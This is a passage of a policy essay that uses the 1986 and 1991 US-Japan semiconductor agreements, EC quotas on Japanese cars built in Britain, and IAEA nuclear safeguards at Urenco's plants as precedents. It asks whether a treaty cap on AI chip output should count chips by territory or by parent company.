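Irwin, an economist who worked for President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers at the time, doubts that these figures proved much. Producers tend to dominate their home markets, and American firms did well in Europe partly because they had long operated there, inside the tariff barrier. If that is right, the SIA was already counting chips from American firms' European plants as American.

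### What Japan promised

Japan settled at the end of July 1986 to avoid heavy duties, and the two governments signed the agreement on 2 September. The public text is GATT's *Arrangement between the Government of Japan and the Government of the United States of America* (1986), which the United States sent to GATT, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization. It contains no target, but Japan undertakes to urge its chip users to buy from "foreign-based firms" and to set up an organisation to help those firms sell.

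The number was in a confidential letter, now public as the Government of Japan's *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986). Japan recognised the American industry's expectation that "foreign capital-affiliated companies" would have "at least slightly above 20 percent" of the Japanese market within five years. It thought this could happen and welcomed it, but added that success would depend on competition, on the efforts of sellers and buyers, and on both governments.

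Washington took this as a commitment, while Tokyo said it had only endorsed a hope. In April 1987 Reagan put 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese imports. The lack of market access accounted for $165 million of that, according to *The 1991 U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement* (Bartl, 1992). That part stayed in force for four years, until the two governments dropped it under a second agreement in June 1991. The new agreement stated the 20% figure openly and moved the deadline to the end of 1992. It described the figure as "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor", as quoted in *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire* (Johnson, 1996).

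### Whom "foreign" covered

Two of the five major American chipmakers, Texas Instruments and Motorola, had chip plants in Japan in 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pact With Japan*. Texas Instruments had built its plant north of Tokyo in 1968, employed about 4,000 Japanese, and made about three quarters of its DRAM in Japan. If chips had been counted by where they were made, these would have been Japanese, and selling more of them in Japan would not have raised the foreign share toward 20%.

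The 1986 arrangement names neither company, and its wording is inconsistent. One paragraph includes a promise to support sales of "foreign-produced semiconductors", which taken alone would exclude anything made in Japan. But the side letter, which contains the target, refers to companies affiliated with foreign capital. The public text uses the same phrase when it opens Japan's research programmes to foreign capital-affiliated companies "established in Japan". So a company could be established in Japan and still be among the companies whose sales the target measured. The 1991 agreement keeps the phrase, referring to "foreign capital-affiliated producers".

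The method of counting also suggests that chips were classified by the company's nationality. According to Bartl, American and other non-Japanese chipmakers reported their sales in Japan directly to the US government under the 1991 agreement, so the figures came from companies rather than customs records of imports. Bartl also reports that the two governments disagreed about chips American firms made in Japan for their own use. That dispute would make little sense if all chips made in Japan counted as Japanese. The head of Texas Instruments, testifying in the Senate Finance Committee's *Renewal of the United States-Japan Semiconductor Agreement* (1991), listed factories in Japan among the investments American firms had made to win business there.

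Chips that Texas Instruments and Motorola made in Japan and sold to Japanese customers therefore almost certainly counted as foreign. By the same logic, a chip NEC made in Scotland and sold in Japan counted as Japanese.

Counting by the company's nationality was also normal practice in the industry. *Final Market Share Estimates* (1989), by the market research firm Dataquest, counted the revenue of Signetics, a Californian chipmaker, under its Dutch owner, Philips.

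"Foreign" officially covered all non-Japanese firms, not just American ones, because GATT's rules forbade Japan to favour one trading partner over the others. The European Community complained that the agreement favoured the United States anyway. A GATT panel rejected that complaint in 1988, partly because the text said "foreign" and partly because both governments denied having a 20% target, according to Kaufman's *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*. In practice the distinction hardly mattered, because American firms had about 13.7% of the market in mid-1991, out of a foreign total of 14.7%.

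The 1986 arrangement sets no threshold for how much foreign capital makes a company foreign. A production treaty that used the same phrase would need one to classify a joint venture like the Dresden fab, where European firms hold 30%.

### Two counts of the same market

The 1986 agreement had no formula for calculating the share either. Tech Monitor reported that by early 1991 the American industry put it at 13.1% and Japan at 17.9%. The share had risen only about two fifths of the way from its starting point of about 8.5% to the target by the American figure, but had nearly reached it by the Japanese one.

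Much of the disagreement was about chips that nobody sold on the open market. IBM was the world's largest chip producer in the mid-1980s, but it made chips for its own computers. The American count used sellers' reports and left IBM out. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) collected its figures from chip users and included the IBM chips in machines that IBM's Japanese subsidiary made and sold in Japan.

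The American count was biased. Hitachi and NEC both sold chips and used their own, and critics whom Kaufman cites objected that the SIA's total included all of their output but excluded IBM's. Dataquest similarly counted a company's in-house chips if it sold any chips on the open market, and excluded companies that sold none. Most American chipmakers were independent sellers and most Japanese ones were divisions of electronics groups, so this rule made the Japanese market look larger without adding much to the foreign share.

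MITI also wanted to count chips that Japanese companies made and American companies sold under their own brands. Counting these as foreign is harder to justify, since both the plant and its owner were Japanese. Counting chips by brand is similar to a rule that would classify Nvidia's Taiwanese-made processors as American.

These choices could make a large difference to the foreign share. For the fourth quarter of 1990, the American count was 13.2% and MITI's was 19%, according to Tech Monitor. The Japanese market was worth roughly $20 billion a year, so a 13.2% share means foreign sales of $2.64 billion at an annual rate. In-house IBM chips were missing from both the foreign sales and the total. Adding x billion dollars of them gives a share of (2.64 + x) / (20 + x), which reaches 19% when x is about 1.43. Japanese-made chips sold under American brands are presumably in the total already,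 so counting them as foreign raises only the foreign sales.

| Count for late 1990, at an annual rate | Foreign chips | Whole market | Foreign share |
|---|---|---|---|
| American count | $2.64 billion | $20 billion | 13.2% |
| Adding in-house chips of American firms | $4.07 billion | $21.43 billion | 19% |
| Reclassifying Japanese-made chips with American brands | $3.80 billion | $20 billion | 19% |

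The second and third rows each assume that one kind of chip explains the whole gap. Both kinds probably contributed, and some of the gap must come from asking buyers in one case and sellers in the other. A third correction would remove the Japanese firms' in-house chips from the total. If they made up a quarter of it, a figure chosen only for illustration, the American count would rise from 13.2% to 17.6% with no change in the number of foreign chips.

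The 1991 agreement narrowed the gap between the US and Japanese figures for foreign market share. The US government was to add up foreign sales, and MITI was to calculate the size of the market. Each side still published its own share, and MITI's still included in-house and branded chips. The SIA recalculated its earlier figures by the new method and got 14% for the end of 1990, while MITI's figure dropped from 19% to 16% as soon as the agreement took effect.

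By the last quarter of 1995, the American figure was 29.6% and the Japanese one 30.2%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Share of Japan Chip Market Sets Record*. In-house chips worth less than 1% of the market would explain the difference, compared with about 7% in 1990.

### Reaching 20%

Foreign companies' share reached 20.2% in the fourth quarter of 1992, just before the extended deadline, which surprised almost everyone. Kaufman notes that the share then stayed slightly below 20% through 1993. It rose to 22.4% for 1994 and 25.4% for 1995. The agreement expired in July 1996.

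Economists mostly accept that foreign firms really gained ground. Irwin attributes the gain to MITI's pressure on Japanese buyers and to a larger American presence in Japan. He finds little evidence that it came from a shift in Japanese demand toward microprocessors, which American firms made best. Parsons (1999), in *Stylized Facts of Firm-Level Investment Behavior in the Semiconductor Industry*, reports that the economist Kenneth Flamm reached a similar conclusion in 1996, finding that most of the increase came from foreign firms penetrating the market.

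Both nevertheless criticize the agreement as a whole. In Parsons's summary, they think it reduced competition and restricted output, which benefited chipmakers in both countries and hurt their customers. Irwin cites reports that Japanese producers made $1.2 billion in profit on one generation of DRAM in 1988. He attributes the American industry's recovery to its move from memory into microprocessors and custom chips, and gives the agreement little credit.

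Johnson, writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, goes further and argues that joint ventures raised the foreign share despite the agreement. But Johnson also writes that the 1991 text's emphasis on long-term relationships led to a surge in such ventures, which partly contradicts that argument.

The evidence for a real gain seems stronger than the evidence that the target was worth the harm it caused. Most of the harm to customers, though, came from the agreement's other half, on dumping, which used a different rule for deciding which chips it covered.

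### Why the parent rule fitted, and what changes under a cap

The American complaint was about how Japanese buyers treated foreign companies. Japan had no tariff on chips by then, but its big electronics firms belonged to *keiretsu*, groups of companies linked by shareholdings and long-standing practice. Firms in these groups preferred to buy from one another, and an American firm would not become a member by moving a fab to Japan. The American firms also wanted revenue to pay for research and new plants, and revenue goes to the parent company wherever the fab is.

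A territory rule would have worked against the agreement's aims. Japanese customers complained that American suppliers had too few engineers and support staff nearby. If Texas Instruments had replaced imports from Texas with chips from its Japanese plant, it would have moved closer to its customers, but the foreign share would have fallen under that rule.

Little of this reasoning applies to a limit on output. A cap on AI chips restricts how many exist, and an accelerator does the same calculations whoever earns the profit. The access argument would apply only if governments saw their allowances mainly as a way to divide the industry's earnings. In that case, Taiwan could reasonably argue that TSMC's income from Phoenix should be counted as Taiwan's.

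A better argument for looking at the parent comes from the dumping half of the agreement. Japan agreed to monitor the prices of chips exported *from Japan*, which is a territory rule. MITI tried to raise those prices by reducing supply, and in early 1987 it told manufacturers to cut production by 32%. This was the closest the agreement came to an output cap, although MITI had no legal power to enforce the cut.

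Companies found ways around the territorial limits. NEC expanded its Scottish plant to avoid the price floors, according to Bartl. Motorola bought finished dies from Toshiba, assembled them in Malaysia and imported them under its own name to escape the dumping duties, according to Irwin. That could work because American customs still treated the country of assembly as a chip's origin. High prices also attracted South Korean firms, which the agreement did not cover.

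A limit on all of NEC's output would have covered the chips it made in Scotland, but it would not have limited Korean companies, and MITI would have had to control a factory in another country. The parent rule is useful against companies that move production to places a cap doesn't cover, which is a serious risk if some states with fabs stay outside the treaty. If every such state joins, the host rule counts NEC's extra Scottish chips toward Britain's cap.

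A cap would also reverse the governments' interests in the count. Japan wanted IBM's in-house chips included because they brought it closer to the target. Under a cap, each government would gain by leaving out as many of its own chips as possible, and would be tempted to exempt those made for internal use. Leaving such chips out was defensible when the aim was to measure sales that outsiders could compete for, but under a limit on AI chips it would let any company with its own fab and data centres make unlimited chips for itself.

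In-house chips were also hard to value. The agreement measured shares in money, but a chip that IBM makes for itself has no sale price. The official text of the 1991 agreement, published as *Japan-United States* (1992), requires products to be valued consistently in the numerator and denominator, but it leaves the adjustment for later discussion. A treaty cap could avoid this problem by counting wafers, which requires no prices.

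## Japanese cars built in Britain

Under the chip agreement, chips that American firms made in Japan almost certainly counted as foreign. In the same years Japan took the opposite view of cars, and wanted those that Nissan built in north-east England to count as European.

Most of the European Community's car-making countries set their own limits on Japanese cars' market share in the 1980s. Italy's was the strictest, at less than 1%. *Do State and Politics Matter?* (Pardi, 2010) reports that Britain had kept Japanese cars to 11% since 1975 and France to 3% since 1977. *Japanese Automobile Lobbying in Brussels* (Spell, 2000) gives limits of 1% for Spain and 14% for Portugal, which both joined the Community in 1986. West Germany officially had no limit, but probably had an informal one of about 15%. Some of these arrangements were very informal. France told Japanese carmakers that it wished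 them to stay within 3%, and companies that ignored the wish, as Suzuki did, lost permission to sell cars there.

A national limit on Japanese cars works only if they can't come in through a neighbouring country. Article 115 of the Community's founding treaty let a government block Japanese goods that arrived through another member state. But the member states had agreed to complete a single market by the end of 1992. After that, as Maloney and McLaughlin point out in *Trade policy volet externe*, a Japanese car could enter through an unprotected country and go on to a protected one.

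Nissan's plant in Sunderland, which built its first production car in July 1986, had already raised a harder problem. If the cars built there were British, France had no right to limit their import.

### Local content as a test of nationality

The British government at first considered a car European once enough of it came from Europe. When Nissan announced its plans in 1981, it spoke of 60% local content at the start and 80% two years later. Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament, reports that Nissan signed an agreement with the government in February 1984 for a much smaller plant.

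The percentages began as industrial policy. Pardi shows from government archives that British parts makers such as Lucas and GKN pressed for them because their main customer, the state-owned carmaker British Leyland, was shrinking. But the percentages soon affected how officials counted the cars. Under the 1984 settlement, Pardi writes, Britain would count Sunderland's output in its own quota for Japanese imports until the end of the decade. A year later the trade secretary, Norman Tebbit, said that Hondas built in Britain would stay outside the quota, since the aim was for them to have enough British content to qualify as European. Honest John's *Swindon engine plant* (1985) reprints the exchange.

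A car's local-content percentage is higher than the share of its parts that comes from local suppliers, because the plant's own work also counts as local. The government estimated that at 80% local content, only two-thirds to three-quarters of the bought-in parts and materials would come from local suppliers (Hansard, 1984). For example, if bought-in parts make up 70% of a car's value and the plant's work makes up the other 30%, an 80% rule allows imported parts to reach 20% of the value. Local suppliers then need to provide only 50 of those 70 percentage points, or 71% of the parts by value.

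Measured local content also depends on the denominator. One MP, Hal Miller, wanted to measure content against direct manufacturing cost rather than the factory-gate price (Hansard's *Motor vehicles imports*). The factory-gate price includes overheads and profit, which make a plant look more local even if it uses no more local parts.

Local content at Nissan's Sunderland plant rose quickly. The first Bluebirds, the plant's original model, had about 40% local parts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *When Is a Nissan Not Really a Nissan?* A Treasury file published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation put local content at 50% while Nissan was still shipping every engine and body panel from Japan. By 1989 about two-thirds of the components were European, and the managing director expected perhaps 80% for the next model, the Primera. Under an 80% test, Sunderland's cars would therefore have counted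 as Japanese in 1989 and European two years later, with no change of owner or assembly line.

A local-content test makes some sense for cars, because a company can ship a car in pieces and have local workers bolt it together. It makes much less sense for a fab, which does nearly all of its front-end processing on site, so the test would mostly measure where the fab buys its silicon, gases and machines.

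### France and the Bluebird

In January 1988 a British minister told Parliament that the European Commission saw no justification in Community law for treating the cars Nissan built in Sunderland differently from others made in the Community (Hansard, 1988). That summer France announced that it would still count the Bluebird toward Japan's 3% limit in the French market unless the car contained at least 80% Community components, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Testing Japan Foothold in Europe*. Nissan had promised Britain that it would reach the same 80% level but had not yet done so.

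Britain replied that the Community had no specific rule on local content, and threatened to go to the European Court. Pardi implies that Community law set a 40% threshold, but the 1988 Bluebird would have met that too. Neither account supports 80% as a legal requirement.

French policy was unclear for months. President Mitterrand and his prime minister, Michel Rocard, gave the British assurances, but French industry officials had not heard of them, according to the summary of a British embassy telegram, the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *UKE Paris telegram 1267 to FCO*. In another, the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *UKE Paris telegram 56 to FCO*, the French industry minister confirms that France will keep counting the cars against Nissan's quota. France was therefore applying a parent rule, because each Bluebird built in Sunderland reduced the number of cars Nissan could export to France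 from Japan. Italy threatened similar restrictions in November 1988, and Nissan asked the British government for help against Spain.

On 6 March 1989 Lord Young, the British trade secretary, asked the Commission to get a formal answer from France. By 17 April he had the answer that France would admit cars built in Sunderland "quite independently" of its imports from Japan, according to Hansard (1989). The Commission's announcement the next day, which Spell quotes, included no local-content condition.

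### Jobs or market share

The French assurance settled the Bluebird's case, but the Community's policy remained unsettled. The Commission wanted to replace the national limits with a temporary Community-wide limit, and suggested that it might have to take Japanese firms' local output "into account in some way". Hansard (1990) records that Britain refused. In June 1990 the Community's trade ministers nevertheless reached what a spokesman called an "apparent consensus" that, for a transitional period, the more cars Japanese firms built in Europe, the fewer they could ship from Japan.

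A year later the prime minister, John Major, told Parliament that cars made in the Community were European "whatever the nationality of the manufacturer". He strongly opposed a single quota for imports and locally built cars, an idea raised in the European Parliament (Hansard). This went further than Britain's practice in the 1980s, when a car's status had depended on its local content. Britain also had the most to gain from Major's position, since Nissan employed about 2,500 people in Sunderland, a depressed shipbuilding town, and Toyota and Honda were setting up plants in Derbyshire and Swindon.

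Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen wanted a single quota for imported Japanese cars and those built in Europe. In October 1990 they drafted a proposal for a transition of about ten years that covered both. ACEA, the carmakers' new association, later settled on a maximum Japanese share of 15%, again counting both. Jacques Calvet, the head of Peugeot, called Britain "a Japanese aircraft carrier off the coast of Europe". He thought his colleagues too soft and refused to sign their paper.

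These companies cared about competition, and a Nissan could take a sale from a Peugeot wherever Nissan had built it. The parent rule suits a limit meant to protect rival firms, while the territory rule suits one meant to keep jobs and factories in Europe.

One weakness in the carmakers' case was that nobody proposed to count as American the vehicles that Ford and General Motors made in Europe, about 1.5 million a year each. Ian Gibson, who ran Nissan's British company and had come from Ford, said he didn't understand how anyone could distinguish the two brands. Japan's negotiators likewise argued that limiting only Japanese-owned plants would discriminate against Japan and violate GATT. A production treaty could avoid this objection by applying its rule to parent companies of every nationality.

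### The Elements of Consensus

The Community and Japan announced their settlement, called Elements of Consensus, on 31 July 1991. The national limits would end, and Japan would monitor its car exports from 1993 to the end of 1999, after which the market would be open. Ballor (2023), in *Liberalisation or protectionism for the single market?*, argues that the Commission used this protection to liberalise the regional market. The Commission needed terms that France and Italy could accept in place of their own quotas.

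The two sides put exports from Japan at 1.23 million vehicles in 1999, in a market they forecast at 15.1 million. They also set levels for the five countries that had their own limits, and officials would meet twice a year to adjust the figures. The import ceiling was based on territory and covered only exports from Japan. Honda and Mitsubishi later shipped more cars to Europe from plants in other countries, which led to new arguments.

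The text seemed clear that, for British-built cars, the Community would not restrict Japanese investment or the free circulation of its products. Commercial Motor's *Open van market for EC* (1991) accordingly told its British readers that sales of any vehicle made in the Community would be unrestricted. But in the final point, Japan also agreed to warn its carmakers that the Commission was worried about what would happen if they concentrated sales of their European-built vehicles on particular national markets.

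The two governments dealt with the total number of locally built cars outside the text, in two scripted oral declarations. Frans Andriessen, the Commission vice-president who led its side, said one of the Commission's working assumptions was that Japanese-owned factories in the Community would be making 1.2 million vehicles a year for sale there by the end of the period. Eiichi Nakao, Japan's trade minister, answered that Japan had based the export figure on total demand and on the supply capacity of Community manufacturers "as a whole". He then reminded Andriessen of the promise not to restrict Japanese investment or sales.

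The 1.23 million imports and 1.2 million locally built cars total 2.43 million, or 16.1% of the forecast market. The Commission could treat that total as what had really been agreed, so that imports should fall if local output exceeded 1.2 million. Nakao's version contains no separate figure for Japanese-owned plants. In that version, Sunderland is part of Europe's capacity, and its growth has no particular consequence.

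The difference would have mattered much more if local output had exceeded the forecast. In 1993 Peter Schmidt, an analyst in Britain, expected Japanese firms to build nearly 2 million cars in Europe in 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan's European Roadblocks*. The table shows the effect of building 2 million under the strictest version of the Commission's reading, in which imports fall by one car for each extra car built locally.

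| Case for 1999 | Local output | Imports from Japan | Japanese firms' share of the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission's forecast | 1.2 million | 1.23 million | 16.1% |
| Higher local output, Commission's reading | 2 million | 0.43 million | 16.1% |
| Higher local output, Japan's reading | 2 million | 1.23 million | 21.4% |

The ambiguity was deliberate. Japan had refused to put local output in the agreement, partly because it feared the United States would demand the same. Noboru Hatakeyama, a Japanese negotiator, recalls in his memoirs that Andriessen begged Nakao to consider the idea for just five minutes, and that Nakao said his answer would not change. The story makes the Japanese side look good, but Spell found that European officials did not deny its main points. The staff of Jacques Delors, the Commission's president, broke the deadlock by proposing that the Commission state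 the link between local output and imports orally and on its own behalf.

### What happened by 1999

The overshoot never happened, because Japanese plants in Europe, which had built about 185,000 cars in 1991, did not expand enough to test the agreement. European Voice (1996) reported that by October 1996 the Commission was asking Japan for one of their regular meetings with nothing controversial left to discuss. In *EU car firms overtake Japan*, Barnard (July 1999) wrote that the limits were no longer an issue and had capped Japan's market share below 12%. That share presumably includes locally built cars, because the import ceiling alone came to about 8%. In a market of 15.1 million cars, a share below 12% would be at most 1.8 million, about 600,000 fewer than the Commission had assumed.

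Spell suspects that the forecast itself held local production back. In 1998 a representative of the Japanese carmakers' association expected output at the European plants to double within five to seven years, which could mean that companies were waiting for the agreement to expire. They had reason to be careful, since the Community could have responded to a surge in local production by blocking their imports. But European car sales also slumped in 1993, and Pardi calculates that Nissan lost more than €2.6 billion in Europe during the 1990s. Losses that large were reason enough to build fewer cars, so the forecast's own effect is hard to establish.

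Meanwhile, Toyota was building a plant in northern France with French subsidies. In March 1999, the French company Renault, still 44% owned by the French state, bought 35% of Nissan. Under a parent rule based on control, Nissan's Sunderland output might then have counted as French instead of Japanese.

The 1991 compromise combined a written limit based on territory with a spoken forecast that took account of the parent company's nationality. Britain could say that its Nissans were European, and the Commission could tell French and Italian carmakers that it had not forgotten them. States negotiating a chip cap could do something similar by setting Taiwan's territorial allowance on the assumption that TSMC will make a certain number of wafers in Arizona. Such a deal would probably be easier to sign than to keep. The Community and Japan never agreed what would happen if the forecast proved too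 low, and they never had to decide because sales were weak. Demand for AI chips is so strong that a forecast for Arizona could prove too low within a year or two.

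## Nuclear safeguards: accounting by territory and by supplier

A cap on AI chips would need inspectors who can count what a plant makes, and the longest experience of that kind is with uranium and plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began inspections in 1962, checks that civil nuclear material does not go into weapons. It records uranium under the state where it is located, whoever owns it. But states that supplied the uranium, or the machines that process it, often attach conditions that apply wherever the uranium goes.

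Most inspections rest on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and obliges every other member to accept IAEA inspections and accounting, together known as safeguards. An IAEA paper explains that earlier safeguards agreements concentrated on particular facilities, while those under the NPT cover a state's whole fuel cycle.

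### What a state answers for

These agreements follow an IAEA document, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153). A state that signs one accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful activities "within its territory, under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere".

The "or" makes this rule broader than one based on territory alone. If a government leased a laboratory in a country outside the NPT, it would presumably still have to declare the uranium there. The wording closes the kind of loophole that let NEC avoid Japan's price floors by making chips in Scotland.

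The accounting provisions of INFCIRC/153 suggest a territorial rule. The IAEA keeps a single inventory for each state, which covers all the safeguarded material in that state "irrespective of its origin". When a government describes a plant to the agency, it has to give the plant's purpose, capacity, location and business address, but not the owner's nationality. Read literally, "control" could imply a parent rule, under which a government that owned an enrichment company would answer for the company's plants abroad and the same uranium would appear in two states' accounts. But the word probably matters most for material that would otherwise be in no state's account.

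### Balancing the books at one plant

A state's account is the sum of many small ones. Operators divide their plants into material balance areas, zones in which they can measure everything that enters or leaves and can take stock when necessary. At the end of each period they work out a balance:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

Suppose one area in a fuel plant has these figures for a year:

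| Entry | Uranium |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, as measured | 200 kg |
| Receipts | 1,000 kg |
| Shipments | 950 kg |
| Stock that should remain | 250 kg |
| Closing stock, as measured | 247 kg |
| Unaccounted for | 3 kg |

Somebody may have taken the 3 kg, or nothing may be missing, because every figure in the table comes from scales and samples that have some error. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), operators, national authorities and IAEA inspectors therefore each test the gap against its estimated uncertainty. If the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 kg, a gap of 3 kg or more in either direction will occur about 13% of the time without any theft. If the standard deviation is 0.5 kg, error cannot plausibly explain a 3 kg gap, and the inspectors will want another explanation.

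The government reports the figures to the IAEA, sending each change in stock within 30 days of the end of the month and each full balance within 30 days of a stocktake. Inspectors compare these reports with the plant's own records, then take their own measurements and samples. They also use seals and cameras so they don't have to remeasure everything on each visit. They give notice of most routine inspections but may carry out some unannounced.

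INFCIRC/153 also limits the amount of routine inspection at each plant. The limit depends on "effective kilograms", a unit that counts material more heavily the closer it is to weapons grade. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the formula multiplies the weight in kilograms by the square of the enrichment. If a plant ships 100 tonnes of 5% enriched uranium a year, that is 100,000 × 0.05², or 250 effective kilograms. Its yearly maximum is 100 person-days of inspection plus 0.4 of a person-day for each effective kilogram, or 200 person-days in total.

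### When a shipment changes accounts

An exporting state remains responsible for nuclear material until the receiving state takes over. The two governments choose when this happens, but it can be no later than the material's arrival. A country does not become responsible merely because the shipment crosses its territory or travels on a ship flying its flag.

An exporter shipping more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material normally has to notify the IAEA at least two weeks before the material is prepared for shipping. Inspectors can then measure it and seal the containers. If the material is going somewhere without IAEA safeguards, the exporting government must arrange for the receiving state to confirm the transfer within three months.

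When a company moves uranium between its own plants in two countries, the uranium leaves one state's account and enters the other's, even though there has been no sale and the owner hasn't changed.

Once inspectors have counted a wafer at the fab, it should stay in the same country's account under a wafer cap, even if it is later shipped abroad. Nuclear safeguards move an entry when the material moves because they track a stock, whereas a cap on output counts production, which happens only once. If a wafer made in Phoenix moved from the American account to Taiwan's when it went there for packaging, TSMC could free up American allowance by shipping its wafers out.

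### Urenco and its plant in New Mexico

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need a few per cent, and weapons usually need around 90%. Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, raises the proportion by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. The governments behind the company guard the centrifuge design closely because the same type of machine can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs.

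According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026), Britain holds a third of Urenco's shares, and the Netherlands and two German utilities, RWE and E.ON, hold the rest. A parent rule would be hard to apply here because Urenco is British by the location of its head office, while an equity rule would divide its output among three countries.

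Urenco lists four enrichment plants in four countries. The safeguards on each depend on where it stands:

| Urenco plant | State where the material is | Basis for IAEA safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Almelo | Netherlands | The NPT requires them |
| Gronau | Germany | The NPT requires them |
| Capenhurst | United Kingdom | Voluntary offer |
| Eunice, New Mexico | United States | Voluntary offer |

So the United States accounts for all the uranium at Eunice, although the plant's owners are European. None of it goes into a British, Dutch or German inventory.

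The NPT does not oblige the United States, as a nuclear-weapon state, to accept inspections, but the United States offered to accept them at its civil plants. The US State Department's *Agreement for the Application of Safeguards in the United States* traces the offer to 1967, when Japan and the European Community's non-nuclear-weapon states objected to a draft NPT that imposed safeguards only on countries without nuclear weapons. They worried that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not their American competitors. The resulting agreement took effect in 1980. Under it, Washington lists the eligible facilities, and the IAEA chooses which to inspect.

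Urenco's home governments wanted more certainty about safeguards before they allowed its centrifuges into New Mexico. They negotiated the Washington treaty of July 1992, published in the German law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, under *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992* (1994). It obliges the United States to put the plant on the list of facilities eligible for IAEA safeguards. All four governments also promise their best endeavours to have the plant under safeguards equivalent to those at Urenco's European plants, but they don't guarantee it. The IAEA has little reason to spend inspectors' time checking whether a country that already has thousands of warheads is diverting reactor fuel.

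France later accepted a stricter condition, although it has nuclear weapons too. Under the Cardiff treaty of 2005, any French enrichment plant that uses the technology must go under IAEA safeguards and stay there.

### Who controls the centrifuges

The home governments' power over Urenco comes mainly from the Almelo treaty of March 1970, which the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971) reproduces. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up a Joint Committee in which each has one vote and every decision must be unanimous. Urenco needs the committee's approval to send centrifuge information or equipment outside the three countries, to license others to use the technology there, or to choose a site for a major plant. The committee can also give Urenco binding orders. Any one of the three governments could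 therefore have stopped the project in New Mexico, much as Taiwan can use its N-2 rule to keep TSMC's newest processes at home.

The Almelo partners nevertheless chose to check material by territory. Their treaty applies whatever safeguards are in force in each country and does not create a separate account for the company.

The Washington treaty applies the partners' conditions in the United States. It allows only peaceful, non-explosive uses of the plant, the centrifuge technology and all the nuclear material inside. The same restriction covers the uranium the plant enriches and any plutonium that a reactor later makes from it. Before exporting the material, the United States must get similar assurances from the receiving government. It may transfer the centrifuge technology only to the other parties to the treaty.

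The host gained some control as well. Under American law, data generated at Eunice can be Restricted Data, the category that covers nuclear secrets. Urenco and its home governments may see such data only through a procedure set out in an annex to the treaty. A chip agreement would face the same problem if TSMC's engineers in Phoenix improved a process their colleagues had developed in Taiwan.

The Cardiff treaty divided the roles further. Areva, the French nuclear company now called Orano, wanted Urenco's centrifuges for its own plants, so the two companies became equal owners of the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which develops and builds the machines. Urenco had been the technology's sole owner until 2006, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). The two companies still compete to sell enrichment. A committee of four governments, again deciding unanimously, controls where ETC's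 technology can go. The treaty text (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology*, 2007) also requires the governments to ensure that owning shares in ETC does not by itself give access to classified information.

The Cardiff treaty did not change the arrangements for Eunice. A further treaty, signed in Paris in 2011, covers later American plants that use ETC's machines. It expressly excludes Eunice, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement regarding the Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations* (2012).

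| Question about the Eunice plant | Answer | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which state accounts for the uranium? | United States | US agreement with the IAEA |
| Which states decided whether the centrifuges could go there? | Britain, the Netherlands and Germany | Almelo, 1970 |
| Which conditions apply to the plant and its products? | Peaceful use and limits on re-export | Washington, 1992 |
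| Which states supervise the company that now develops the centrifuges? | The same three, and France | Cardiff, 2005 |

The partners' control is weaker when one of them wants to use the technology at home. In June 2026 the British government asked Urenco to help it make fuel for military reactors. British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. The Almelo treaty forbids Urenco to produce such uranium for weapons but does not mention submarine fuel. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, neither the Almelo treaty nor the Cardiff treaty gives the other governments legal power to stop Britain from building a separate military plant.

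In practice, the Netherlands, Germany or France could stop the project by having its representatives in ETC vote against supplying the centrifuges Britain would need. The panel expects them to let it go ahead. The Dutch government has already told its parliament that Urenco is obliged to cooperate, and France uses ETC's machines to enrich uranium for its own naval reactors.

So the partners have more power over Britain through their ability to refuse the next delivery of machines than through the treaties. The same is probably true of fabs. A host state could seize a TSMC plant, but it would still depend on foreign suppliers for new equipment and parts, and on Taiwan for the next manufacturing process.

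### Suppliers' labels on uranium

Some states keep track of uranium after selling it. Australia exports uranium only to countries that have signed a nuclear cooperation agreement. The buyer promises to use it peacefully and under IAEA safeguards. The buyer also needs Australia's consent before passing the uranium to another country, enriching it to 20% or more, or reprocessing the spent fuel. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office's *Annual Report 2024-25* lists managing these agreements among the office's main tasks.

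American reactor operators took delivery of 18,040 tonnes of uranium in 2025, and 15% of it was Australian, according to World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation*. The Australian share was about 2,700 tonnes. Canada supplied 32% and attaches its own conditions.

Plants mix uranium from many mines, so nobody can track the atoms from each one. Officials instead apply a supplier's conditions to an equivalent amount. Suppose an enrichment plant in the United States turns 1,000 kg of natural uranium, 150 kg of it Australian, into 100 kg of reactor-grade uranium and 900 kg of depleted uranium. Australia's conditions apply to 15% of each product, or 15 kg of the reactor-grade uranium and 135 kg of the depleted uranium. The American inventory includes all 1,000 kg, and Australia's records also include 150 kg of it.

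At Eunice, the Washington treaty would also apply to the Australian part. A single kilogram could then be in the United States' inventory and be subject to one condition from Australia, because it was mined there, and another from Urenco's home governments, because of the machines that enriched it.

Critics of Australia's uranium exports object that this accounting exists only on paper, because atoms from an Australian mine may end up in a warhead while uranium from elsewhere carries the Australian label. The usual answer is that the atoms are interchangeable, so it matters only that an equal amount stays under Australia's conditions. That seems right, but it does not address the more serious complaint that a country with a secure supply of civil uranium can spare more of its own for weapons.

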